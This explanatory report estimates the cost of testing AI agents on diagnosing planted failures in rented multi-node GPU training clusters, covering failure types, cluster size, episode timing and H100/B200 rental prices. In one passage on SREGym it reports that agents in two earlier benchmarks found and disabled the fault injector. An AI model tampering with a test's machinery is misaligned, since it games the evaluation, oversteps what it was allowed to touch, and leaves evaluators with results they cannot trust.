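# The cost of testing AI agents on failure diagnosis in rented multi-node GPU clusters

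## What a diagnosis test on a real cluster involves and what has to be paid for

Failure diagnosis in the training of large AI models means finding out why a training run has crashed, stalled, slowed down or begun to compute the wrong thing. Engineers still do most of it, but AI agents (language models that can run commands and read the results) have begun to do some of it. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that traces training failures in production at Amazon, where a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem it finds. The most direct way to test how far such an agent can be trusted is to rent a cluster, break something in it and see whether the agent can identify the fault.

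### How a training run works and how it fails

A large model does not fit on one GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic of training, so engineers split the model and its training data across many GPUs. The GPUs sit in servers called nodes, eight to a node, and a fast network connects the nodes. ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*), which would fill 1,536 such nodes.

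Training runs in steps, and the GPUs exchange results in each one. In a common arrangement, each GPU calculates a correction to the model from its share of the data, the cluster adds the corrections together, and each GPU receives the total before starting the next step. This kind of exchange is called a collective operation, and no GPU can finish it until every GPU in the group has joined. A step therefore takes as long as the slowest GPU needs. If one GPU never joins, the rest wait, so a single bad network card can idle a thousand healthy GPUs.

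Clusters with so many parts fail often. *CCL-D* (2026) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs failed 419 times in 54 days. The simplest kind of failure is a crash. For example, a process runs out of memory, the operating system kills it, and the job stops with an error that usually identifies the cause.

A hang produces no such error. Wen and colleagues encountered one in the first multi-node run of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The run never completed its first step. Every GPU looked busy, nothing appeared in the log, and one exchange stayed pending on a single GPU.

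In a slowdown the job carries on, only later than it should. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, show a job on 4,096 GPUs in which many steps took more than twice the expected time. The loss came to about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing. (A GPU-hour is one GPU rented for one hour, whether it works or idles.)

Silently wrong numbers are the worst of the four because the run looks healthy. When Wen and colleagues loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b into one training framework, the loading code swapped rows and columns in a set of weight matrices. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not reveal the error. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, started at 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, but then fell as it should in training. Faulty hardware can do similar damage. If one GPU returns a wrong but valid number, the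 next collective operation mixes it into the total, and every GPU in the group ends up with the corrupted result.

### What a diagnosis consists of

The symptom of a failure seldom identifies its cause. Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT* that because all the GPUs stop together, the first one to report a timeout may be a healthy one that was waiting for another. Different faults also produce the same symptom. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 26 hangs, 21 caused by the infrastructure and 5 by users' own code. But user code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses.

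ByteDance has automated much of the work, and its software's steps show roughly what the job involves. The software reads logs, exit codes and metrics such as temperature and network traffic. If these point clearly to one node, it removes the node and restarts the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Otherwise, it stops the run and tests the GPUs with NVIDIA's own diagnostics, then the links inside each node, then the exchange of data between each node and its neighbours. If none of these tests finds a fault, it tries the run again in case the fault has passed. If the run fails once more, it undoes recent changes to the code.

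The remaining cases go to a replay procedure, which can occupy many nodes at once. In a cluster of 24 nodes, numbered 0 to 23, the software splits the nodes into six groups of four consecutive nodes and reruns a reduced version of the job in each group. Suppose the group with nodes 12 to 15 fails. The software then regroups the nodes by their remainder when divided by six and reruns the job, and this time the group with nodes 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only node 13 is in both failing groups, so the procedure has identified the faulty node in two rounds, each of which used all 24 nodes.

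Some diagnoses need far less machine time. Amazon's agent had to explain why a run on eight nodes ran out of memory. It reproduced the error on one node in about three minutes, and locating the cause took roughly half an hour of a single node's time. A tester would still need to supply all eight nodes, because the agent did not know at the outset that one would be enough. Part of its work was to establish that communication between the nodes had nothing to do with the error, and supplying only one node would have revealed this in advance.

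A diagnosis ends with a check of the cause or the fix, for which Wen and colleagues have the failed job rerun with one thing changed. A restart that happens to work is weaker evidence, and *CCL-D* warns that the run may well fail again if the bad node is still in the cluster.

### Why testers plant the fault themselves

A tester could give the agent past failures from a real cluster to diagnose. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) finds that research on AI clusters includes evaluations of diagnosis on production incidents, but none of whether the agent can then repair the fault. Code-repair benchmarks do not fill this gap because, according to *DDBench* (2026), their graders rely on tests that run in a sandbox, which rules out bugs that only a multi-node cluster can reproduce.

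Past incidents are hard to use as test cases because their true causes are often uncertain. Across 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, a plain retry cleared 22.70% of failures, which left their causes to guesswork. In another case, the software removed six nodes to clear a hang, and it took several days of stress testing to discover that two of them had defective GPU cores. Few testers will investigate every test case for that long.

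Fault injection avoids this difficulty because the tester causes the failure and so knows what it is, where it is and when it began. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this on two rented GPUs for *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*. They caused crashes by having one process use up all the memory, and slowdowns by having one process pause for a fixed time before every exchange. They collected 220 labelled runs, 100 of them healthy.

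Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to fault-injection tools that create only symptoms. Their *SREGym* is a live test for agents that look after cloud services, not GPU training, though much carries over. If a tool throttles a processor, the agent has no defect to find, and the only fix is to turn the tool off. By that standard, the artificial pause in Cui and colleagues' slowdown is also a symptom. It was suitable for testing whether software could detect a failure from logs, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor test of repair. Clark and colleagues also hide the injection machinery from the agent, because in two earlier benchmarks an agent could find the injector and disable it.

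The answers then have to be marked. Clark and colleagues had a language model compare the agent's written diagnosis with the known cause, using nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent named the right component, got the details right and judged the extent of the damage correctly. On a sample of 100 answers, the model's verdicts agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. Checking only whether the system works again at the end would be a mistake in a test of diagnosis, because in their experiments agents that had named the wrong cause still fixed the system in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions.

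Wang planted faults in a cluster of 16 GPUs, then used a diagnostic tool to find them, and states that the success rates apply to the planted faults and not to physical failures in general. An agent's score on planted faults has the same limit, however carefully the test is done.

### What the evaluator pays for

A fault scenario is one specific failure set up for the agent to diagnose, such as a slow network link on one node. An episode is one attempt by one agent at one fault scenario. It starts when the agent is given the cluster and ends when the cluster is reset. Agents do not behave identically each time, so the tester repeats each scenario, and each repeat is called a trial. The suite is all the episodes run to score one agent.

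The rental charge runs for the whole episode. The tester first starts the nodes, checks that they are healthy, starts a training job and plants the fault. The agent then reads, thinks and probes. Afterwards the tester removes the fault and restores the cluster so that the next attempt starts clean. Wang observes that in real training, reserved GPUs keep accruing GPU-hours while a job waits for its diagnosis, and the same holds in a test. "Billed hours" therefore means all the hours paid for, including set-up, idle time while the agent thinks, and reset.

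The cost of a suite is then

**suite cost = episodes × (GPUs × billed hours × price per GPU-hour + model usage) + fixed costs**

The number of episodes is the number of scenarios times the number of trials per scenario. Model usage is the charge for running the agent's language model, which providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Fixed costs don't depend on the number of episodes. They include writing the code that injects the faults, testing that each fault reliably produces symptoms, and checking the grader against human judgement.

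The worked examples assume three reference episodes, chosen to span the range of clusters a tester might plausibly rent. All three last equally long, so they differ only in cluster size.

| Reference episode | Nodes | GPUs | Billed hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| Medium | 16 | 128 | 3 | 384 |
| Large | 128 | 1,024 | 3 | 3,072 |

The small case is the size of Wang's test cluster. The medium case has 16 nodes, the most that Wen and colleagues recommend for training any of the five models they examined. The large case is about the size of a 1,000-GPU production job that Wan and colleagues describe, and a sixteenth the size of the 16,384-GPU cluster that trained Llama 3.

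For the price, the examples take $3.08 per GPU-hour for an H100, a widely rented NVIDIA data-centre GPU. That was the reading of the Silicon Data rental index in late November 2026, and it lies between the $2.74 for actual transactions and the $3.53 for advertised rates in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One medium episode then costs

128 GPUs × 3 hours × $3.08 = 384 GPU-hours × $3.08 ≈ $1,183

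before model usage and fixed costs. At this rate, ten minutes in which the agent ponders a log file while 128 GPUs stand by cost about $66.

Model usage looks cheap by comparison. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested used between 0.4 and 2 million tokens per run on average, and even at $50 per million tokens, 2 million would cost $100. The cost could grow with the cluster, though. In Cui and colleagues' tests, prompts containing the raw communication logs of a two-GPU run averaged about 13,800 tokens. At the same rate per GPU, reading all the logs of a 128-GPU job once would take nearly 900,000 tokens, although a sensible agent would read only some of them.

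The reference suite, also an assumption, has 40 fault scenarios with 5 trials each, or 200 episodes per agent. Published studies use quite different numbers. Clark and colleagues ran 90 scenarios three times each for every agent and noise setting. Cui and colleagues repeated each configuration ten times, which they call a compromise between capturing variation between runs and limiting the cloud bill.

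Each repeat costs as much as the one before, so evaluators look for substitutes that need fewer machines or none. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar substitute from OpenAI, a version of its research-replication benchmark PaperBench that never runs the code. It costs about half as much per attempt and was made for groups that could not afford the original. A substitute for a cluster test may not fully measure diagnosis, because an agent that receives only a recording of a failure can sort through logs but cannot probe the cluster and watch how it responds.

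## Setting the number of nodes and the length of an episode

A tester can spend less by renting fewer nodes or shortening the episode, but cutting either too far makes the test less informative. On a cluster that is too small, some faults never appear, and others take no skill to find. If the episode is too short, an agent that was making progress toward the diagnosis gets the same score as one that was making none.

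### The smallest cluster for each kind of fault

Most faults begin inside a single server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions of a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. A single server's hardware, operating system or maintenance caused 489 of them (72%), and network switches and cables caused 5%. Judging only by where faults begin, a tester could run most of a test suite on one node.

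The hard part is finding the server, and for that the agent needs other servers to search among.

| Smallest cluster | Faults that appear | What a smaller cluster loses |
|---|---|---|
| One node | Failing or overheating GPU, memory errors, most crashes | Exchanges between GPUs |
| Two or more nodes | Faulty network links, mismatched collective calls that look like network faults | The network between nodes, and with it a rival explanation for every hang |
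| Tens of nodes | One slow node among many, overloaded storage | The healthy majority that makes the slow node stand out |
| Hundreds or more | Network congestion, rare race conditions, restart storms | Heavily shared switches, enough machines for rare events, other people's jobs |

One node is enough to test whether an agent can examine a suspect machine. Salpekar and colleagues use one server to look for wrong results that trigger no error message. They make training fully repeatable, so every run on the same data should produce an identical checkpoint, and a difference points to faulty hardware. But a one-node test doesn't show whether an agent can work out which node to suspect, because the agent is given only one.

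Mismatched collective calls, in which GPUs start their exchanges in different orders and wait for one another indefinitely, need only two GPUs. A second node still matters because it adds the network between servers as a possible cause. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) explains that the deadlock ends in the same timeout as a network failure, so engineers first have to establish whether the training script is at fault.

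With only two nodes, though, link faults are hard to diagnose. When a transfer fails, the agent has to decide whether the sender or the receiver is at fault. The obvious test is to pair each of them with a healthy third node, which the small reference cluster lacks. In 2.2% of Salpekar and colleagues' tests, Meta's own diagnosis tool could only narrow the search to a few servers, typically because it could not tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault.

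A slow node can be identified only by comparing it with nodes running at normal speed. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system with diagnostic agents. Healthy nodes in a synchronous job produce similar metrics, so the system treats a node as suspect when its metrics differ from those of the others. ARGUS, the Tencent tracing system that Zhou and colleagues built, compares how long the two GPUs in each pair take to do the same operation, expresses the difference as a distance, and scores each GPU by its average distance from the others.

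Applying the same scoring to whole nodes shows why the number of nodes matters. Suppose one of *n* nodes is slow, the others are identical, and the slow node is at distance *d* from each of them. The slow node scores *d*, and each healthy node scores *d*/(*n* − 1). With two nodes, both score *d*, so the scores can't be used to identify the slow one. With 16, the slow node scores 15 times as much as any other.

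Zhou and colleagues needed this kind of comparison to diagnose an audio-model job on about 500 GPUs. The job ran slower than expected, but its step times were steady. Some groups of GPUs took far longer than others over the same exchanges, which led the engineers to two machines with faulty PCIe links, the connections inside a server. They could not have made this comparison on a cluster with only the slow group.

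Adding nodes also puts more load on shared equipment. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60 nodes but not in tests on two to four. The bottleneck might not appear at 16 nodes either.

Reproducing network congestion can take even more machines. In one Meta cluster that Kokolis and colleagues describe, 20 servers form a pod, and only traffic between pods crosses the next level of switches. Sixteen rented nodes could all be in one pod, so their traffic would never reach that level. Reproducing a rare race condition, a bug that occurs only when events happen in a certain order, also takes many machines. If it occurs once in 10,000 node-hours, a three-hour episode has about a 4% chance of producing it on 128 nodes and a 0.5% chance on 16.

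Even a 128-node cluster cannot reproduce every effect of a failure. Kokolis and colleagues saw one 1,024-GPU job fail and requeue 35 times, preempting other jobs 548 times. A tester who rents exactly 128 nodes (1,024 GPUs) can reproduce the restarts but not the preemptions, because there are no other jobs to preempt.

The cluster on which engineers met a fault may be much larger than a test of it needs. In Zhou and colleagues' largest case, a job on about 10,000 GPUs slowed from roughly 30 seconds per step to over 90. Eight GPUs were computing slowly, which held up the group of 32 with which they exchanged data, and the delay spread from there. A monitoring system had also reported a network port down on one of the affected nodes, so the operators scheduled a network repair, which was the wrong remedy. A group of 32 GPUs fills four nodes, so a test on 16 nodes can include the slow group,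 three healthy groups and the misleading alert, which is most of what made the case hard.

The medium cluster is therefore a sensible default. Two nodes are enough for crashes and simple link faults, and 128 are worth paying for only in the few scenarios that depend on scale and cannot be emulated on fewer machines. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues similarly validated their diagnosis tool by injecting hangs into jobs of hundreds of GPUs, although they run it on jobs of 32,000 GPUs and more.

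### Where the three hours go

The reference episode divides into six phases. The durations are estimates, and the timings behind them come mostly from production clusters.

| Phase | Minutes | Does it grow with the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks | 30 | Little, if the nodes run their tests in parallel |
| Start of the job and healthy baseline | 20 | Yes |
| Injection and first symptoms | 10 | Little; the timeout setting matters more |
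| Agent's work | up to 90 | Yes, with every restart the agent orders |
| Confirming the repair | 15 | Yes, because it includes a restart |
| Reset | 15 | Yes, for the same reason |
| **Total** | **180** | |

**Health checks.** Wan and colleagues timed the conventional stress tests for five kinds of fault. The tests took 518 seconds for GPU computing errors, 288 for network errors, 168 for operating-system crashes, 600 for GPU memory errors and 120 for missing GPUs. Run one after another, they would take 28 minutes.

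A quicker check would be risky on a large cluster. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 "lemon" nodes, about 1.2% of the larger of two Meta clusters, that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but that routine health checks had not caught. More than 85% of the lemons that the team identified across both clusters failed a test on closer examination. If the same share of a rental company's nodes were lemons, a random set of two nodes would have a 2% chance of containing at least one, a set of 16 would have an 18% chance, and a set of 128 would have a 79% chance. Even thirty minutes of testing will not find every lemon. In ByteDance's clusters, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the GPUs that silently corrupt data.

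Kokolis and colleagues put the time to initialise a job after a restart at 5 to 20 minutes. Wan and colleagues measured 454 seconds, or nearly 8 minutes, to requeue a job on 128 machines. Connecting the GPUs is usually a small part of this time. *BootSeer* (2025) reports a production job in which setting up the model took 41 seconds, including 6.7 seconds to connect the GPUs. It also reports that loading the checkpoint and the data can take longer than any other step.

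The agent also needs a record of normal running to compare with the failure. In Salpekar and colleagues' runs, the first step could take several minutes and later ones took about 20 seconds. At that pace, 20 minutes allow roughly 30 normal steps.

**Injection and symptoms.** A crash shows up within about a minute, and ByteDance's monitoring detects an overheating GPU in 10 seconds and a dead network card in 30. A hang takes longer because the software reports an error only after a timeout expires. Wan and colleagues give about 10 minutes as the default in PyTorch, the usual training framework, but they also mention timeouts of 30 or 60 minutes in the communication library beneath it. With the longer timeouts, the tester would pay for an idle cluster before the agent started. Shortening the timeout is cheaper, as is handing the cluster to the agent once the job has made no progress for 10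 minutes.

The confirmation and reset phases each include a restart. On 128 machines, the restart leaves about 7 minutes for confirmation, enough for about 20 steps at normal speed. Twenty steps can show that a crash, a hang or a steady slowdown is gone, but they are weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone.

The reset has to undo both the planted fault and whatever the agent did, including side effects that are easy to miss. ByteDance once traced a slowdown to NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which had lifted a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency and so made them run more slowly than intended. If an agent ran the same tool, the next episode could begin with a second, unplanned fault.

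These phases can take longer on larger clusters. Wan and colleagues' requeue time rose from 454 seconds on 128 machines to 768 seconds on 1,024. Salpekar and colleagues found that the time to connect all the GPUs rose from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds at 98,000, while the time to load checkpoints and software hardly changed. Three hours is therefore enough for all three reference clusters, with some time to spare on the smallest. A tester who rented 1,024 nodes would have to add about five minutes to each phase with a restart, or the confirmation would have time for only a few steps.

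### How long a diagnosis takes

The agent's 90 minutes are half of the episode and the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has published timings for agents on a suite of planted training failures. The closest substitute is SREGym, the test for cloud services that Clark and colleagues published in May 2026.

SREGym sets up a live cloud application, such as a social network or a hotel booking service, and introduces a fault. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and submits again when it considers the repair finished. In half of the runs, the system also produced two distractions every five minutes, each lasting two minutes and unrelated to the fault. Clark and colleagues stopped every agent after 30 minutes and recorded timed-out runs as 30 minutes.

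Without distractions, the average time to a diagnosis ranged from 1.9 minutes for Stratus, a specialised agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 11.2 minutes for the same agent running Kimi K2.5. Claude Code, a general coding agent, took 4.9 minutes with Sonnet but diagnosed 72.6% of cases correctly, compared with 61.5% for Stratus with the same model. The average time to repair ranged from 6.3 to 22.5 minutes. With a 30-minute limit, an average of 22.5 suggests that many of the slowest agent's runs were cut off and would have taken longer.

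There are two reasons not to copy the 30-minute cap. First, SREGym's faults were mostly in software, whereas 78% of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data were related to hardware. Second, agents did badly on the hardware fault that Clark and colleagues describe in detail, a disk that returned intermittent read errors. In nine runs without distractions, the agents blamed the application and never identified the disk as the cause.

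The other reason is that tests take longer on a training cluster. An agent that restarts a 128-node job to check an idea waits nearly 8 minutes, and if the fault is a hang, it may have to wait another 10 for the timeout. An episode of 30 minutes allows one such attempt, and one of 90 minutes allows five. The extra hour costs up to $394 in a medium episode.

The time human engineers take to diagnose failures also supports a longer limit. At ByteDance, engineers took 2 to 15 minutes to locate the cause of a failure with a clear error, but more than 90 minutes for one communication hang. Failures in which the loss became "not a number" (an invalid result that spreads through later calculations) took the company's automated system an average of 71 minutes to resolve, and two hours at worst. A 90-minute limit would be long enough for the average failure of this kind but not the longest.

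Good tools shorten diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues' tool completes an analysis in under five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs, and identified the faulty server in 97.8% of its tests. Zhou and colleagues, writing in June 2026 about a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, say that agents working from ARGUS's findings can cut the average diagnosis from tens of minutes to minutes. They call this preliminary experience and don't report the number of cases or the accuracy. ARGUS has also usually narrowed thousands of GPUs to a few suspects before their agents start. A tester who supplies such a tool can set a shorter time limit, but the agent's score will then depend partly on the tool.

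The agent has at most 90 minutes, and an episode costs less if it finishes early. If it finishes in 10 minutes, a medium episode drops from 384 GPU-hours to 213 and from $1,183 to $657, provided the tester can release the nodes or start the next episode immediately. The episode's other 90 minutes are billed however well the agent performs.

### Faults that do not fit

Slow divergence, in which the training loss drifts off course over thousands of steps, does not fit in a three-hour episode. At 20 seconds a step, a drift that takes 5,000 steps to become visible needs almost 28 hours. Running the medium cluster for that long uses about 3,556 GPU-hours, or $11,000, before the agent has done anything.

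Silent corruption can be just as slow to trace. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to numerical problems on seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to values above 10 million. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines with a fault that appeared only with certain types of data.

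Other faults are visible only in a long history. Kokolis and colleagues set their criteria for lemon nodes from 28 days of records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. An agent with three hours of data could easily confuse a daily dip in speed with a fault.

A tester can include some of these cases by starting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the problem appears and giving the agent the earlier logs. The agent can then read the history but cannot rerun it. The tester can also make a rare fault occur more often so that it fits within the episode, though this makes the fault easier to find.

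### Why testers cannot wait for natural failures

Waiting for a rented cluster to fail by itself costs more than running a large episode with a planted fault, though planting faults takes work. Kokolis and colleagues report the usually quoted mean time to failure, 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, one natural failure takes about 8,090 GPU-hours, which cost about $24,900. A complete large episode with a planted fault costs $9,462.

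The cost of waiting is probably much higher, because other figures in Kokolis and colleagues' paper imply that failures are more than 7.9 hours apart. They report 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days for the larger cluster, which works out at one every 29 hours for 128 nodes. They also put the mean time to failure of jobs on about 4,000 GPUs at around 10 hours, and a job a quarter of that size should fail less often. Their data are also from A100 GPUs, an older model. According to *TrainMover* (2024), which repeats the 7.9 hours, an earlier study found that the H100 runs twice as long between failures.

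The wait for a failure is longer on newer clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Lablup recorded 10 GPU failures on 504 GPUs, apparently within 55 days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware trouble almost every week. For two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues list 155 incidents in about three months of one and 94 in about one month of the other, not counting deliberate restarts. ARGUS gives no interruption rate, because Zhou and colleagues measure the computing time lost to slowdowns.

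The table converts these figures to a common scale, on the assumption that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Source | GPU-hours per failure | Average wait on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, 7.9-hour figure | 8,090 | 8 hours | $24,900 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, rate per node, larger cluster | 29,500 | 29 hours | $91,000 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 50,700 | 49 hours | $156,000 |
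| Lablup | 66,500 | 65 hours | $205,000 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 73,500 | 72 hours | $226,000 |
| *LLM360 K2* | 80,600 | 79 hours | $248,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 83,500 | 82 hours | $257,000 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 134,000 | 131 hours | $412,000 |

The sources count different kinds of failure. For example, Lablup's figure covers only GPU failures, while Wan and colleagues include faults in users' code. Even so, the figures from 2025 and 2026 all lie between about 65,000 and 135,000 GPU-hours per failure. The A100 and Llama 3 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

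A smaller cluster costs less per hour but fails less often, so the expected number of GPU-hours per failure stays the same. At Salpekar and colleagues' rate, a tester with two nodes would wait 217 days on average for one failure. An unplanned failure can still spoil an episode, and that cost is a separate item in the full bill.

The tester also cannot choose which failures occur, and some kinds are rare. In three months of incidents across ByteDance's platform, slowdowns made up 0.8% and "not a number" failures 0.3%. Many natural failures would be too easy to be worth testing. Automation handled nearly all of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of the Llama 3 run, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. That is one hard case for every 7 million GPU-hours, which cost about $22 million at the reference price.

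Meta planted about 1,500 faults to test its diagnosis tool. Even its 32,000-GPU job, which would fail about every two and a half hours at Salpekar and colleagues' rate, would have taken more than five months to produce that many natural faults.

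## Finding the price of a GPU-hour

The reference price of $3.08 comes from an index, and few testers will pay exactly that. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) listed H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. The price of the same chip varies with who rents it out, how long the renter commits for and what the chip is connected to. Many of the cheapest offers could not host a multi-node episode.

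### Why one chip has many prices

The lowest prices, $1.38 to $1.49 in IntuitionLabs' list, come from small clouds and from marketplaces where owners of spare hardware rent it to strangers. The highest, $11.68 to $12.29, are the on-demand rates of the largest clouds (hyperscalers). Google's list price for a server with eight H100s is $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per GPU. Neoclouds, cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, charge prices in between. The $2.74 that EconoTimes gave for completed rentals in mid-October came from an index of neocloud deals that gives larger rentals more weight.

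To run the episodes, a tester needs whole eight-GPU nodes on one fast network. Sixteen cheap GPUs from a marketplace may be in different buildings with only an ordinary internet connection between them, and a training job spread across them would run so slowly that one bad link would hardly stand out. The tester can still use them to write and debug the fault-injection code.

The length of the commitment matters as much as the seller. On-demand rental lets the renter start and stop at will, which suits a three-hour episode if enough nodes are free. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026. Sixteen free nodes are usually harder to find than two, and they may not be close together on the network.

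Interruptible rental is cheaper because the provider can take the machines back at any time. Losing any node ends the episode, so the risk grows with the size of the cluster. If the provider reclaims 1% of nodes each hour, independently of one another, a three-hour episode has a 6% chance of losing at least one node on the small cluster, 38% on the medium one and 98% on the large one. A reclaimed node is also a real failure that the tester did not plant, and the agent might reasonably report that failure instead of the planted one. Interruptible nodes are therefore suitable for rehearsals and perhaps for the small cluster.

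Any episode can run on GPUs rented by the year, which usually cost the least per hour. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis put H100 prices per GPU-hour at $1.50 to $2.05 on one-year contracts and $2.20 to $3.00 on demand. But renting 16 nodes for a year buys 1.12 million GPU-hours, and the reference suite needs only 76,800 on the medium cluster. Only an organisation that already holds a yearly contract would use one for testing, and its cost would be the value of the training that the test displaced.

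The remaining option is a short reservation, a block of nodes booked for fixed dates and paid for whether used or not. It fits a multi-node suite best, but short commitments can be expensive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million, so short-term customers paid two to four times as much. This ratio is rough because the comparison mixes companies and chip generations. A long commitment does not always bring a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure future capacity.

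### Prices in early December 2026

No single source gives a current price for every chip and every kind of rental. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers all four NVIDIA chips a tester is likely to consider, but it does not name the index behind its figures. Akash Network, which sells computing capacity, reproduces the August medians of prices posted by 69 providers. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists what AWS, Amazon's cloud division, charges for short reservations. The table uses AWS's US prices from before a revision scheduled for October 2026.

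| Price per GPU-hour | Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | Late November | $3.08 | – | – | – |
| Range of four B200 indexes | Early December | – | – | $6.62–8.92 | – |
| EconoTimes, implied rental price | 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
| Akash Network, median posted price | August | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 | $7.98 |
| AWS, short reservation | Before October revision | $5.19 | $5.97–6.87 | $12.36 | $14.04 |

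The H100 figures from Silicon Data and EconoTimes are within 5% of each other. For the B200, a newer chip, the indexes of Ornn, Platts, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis ranged from $6.62 to $8.92, so the highest was 35% above the lowest. Much of that difference arises because the four publishers' methods measure different things.

Ornn's index tracks actual rental deals, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip rental market (Parekh, 2026). It therefore includes any discounts buyers negotiated, but it also depends on who signed a deal that week.

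Platts, the price-reporting business of S&P Global, began publishing GPU prices only on 1 December. It issues 16 prices a day, covering four chips, on-demand and interruptible service, and two units, dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The B200 therefore has two hourly prices, and a reader who uses the interruptible one by mistake will budget for machines that the provider may take back during the test.

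Silicon Data also gives separate figures for immediate (spot) rental and for contracts of 12 and 24 months, as quoted in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

Every hour, SemiAnalysis takes one price from each provider and calculates a weighted average in which the largest clouds count for more. Those clouds charge high on-demand prices, but SemiAnalysis favours sources whose prices move with the market over fixed list prices, and its H100 index was only $2.80 in March 2026, a quarter of Google's list price. Its H100 and B200 indexes are not quite comparable, because only the H100 index includes a survey of contract prices. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps and carries a provider's last price forward when a new one is missing, either of which can make the index lag in a volatile week.

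None of these publishers describes an index for renting a group of nodes on a fast network for a few days, which is what the tester wants. A seller's own terms are a better guide to the price of such a rental.

### Amazon's Capacity Blocks as a worked example

An AWS Capacity Block reserves GPU servers for fixed dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* recommends it for work lasting "days or weeks at a time". AWS places the servers in a block close together on a non-blocking network, which lets them all communicate at full speed at once, as a 16-node episode requires.

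One block can contain up to 64 servers, though not for every chip in every region, and a customer can hold up to 256 servers across all blocks on any date. The medium cluster fits in one block. The large cluster of 128 nodes needs two, and AWS promises to place servers close together only within a block. A tester who joins two blocks should measure the network between them before planting any faults, because a slow connection could otherwise be mistaken for a planted fault.

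Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, and some blocks can start within 30 minutes. All blocks end at 11:30 UTC, and AWS starts shutting the servers down at 11:00 on the last day. A tester therefore buys time in days rather than three-hour episodes, and any hours the suite doesn't use add to its cost. Customers cannot cancel a block, move it to other dates or split it, so a tester whose fault-injection code is not ready on the day loses the money.

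Before the October revision, an eight-GPU H100 server cost $41.528 an hour in the United States, or $5.191 per GPU. Sixteen servers for 24 hours then cost

16 × 24 × $41.528 ≈ $15,947

and AWS takes the full amount when the customer books. Linux adds nothing to the bill, while Red Hat's version of it adds about $1.84 per server-hour.

The price of a GPU-hour depends on the region and the server model. The same H100 server cost 9% less in Tokyo, London, Stockholm and several other regions than in the United States, and a diagnosis test can run in those regions unless its data must stay in the US. An H200 in the US cost $5.97 an hour in one AWS server model and $6.865 in another.

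AWS revises these prices regularly. An example on its pricing page uses the March 2025 H100 rate of $31.464 per server-hour, and the rate before the October 2026 revision was 32% higher. The tester pays the price on the day of purchase even if the block starts after a revision, so booking early protects against an increase for up to eight weeks but also means missing any decrease.

### How prices moved in 2025 and 2026

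The price of renting an H100 fell for most of the chip's history. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell from $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.60 in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.79 in July. Prices for one-year contracts were lowest in October 2025, when the middle half lay between $1.45 and $1.95.

One-year contract prices then rose, and by April 2026 they ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint 41% higher than six months earlier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described how hard it was to find a cluster to rent that spring. The composite index barely changed, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by then. A planner who watched only that index would have missed both the rise in contract prices and the shortage.

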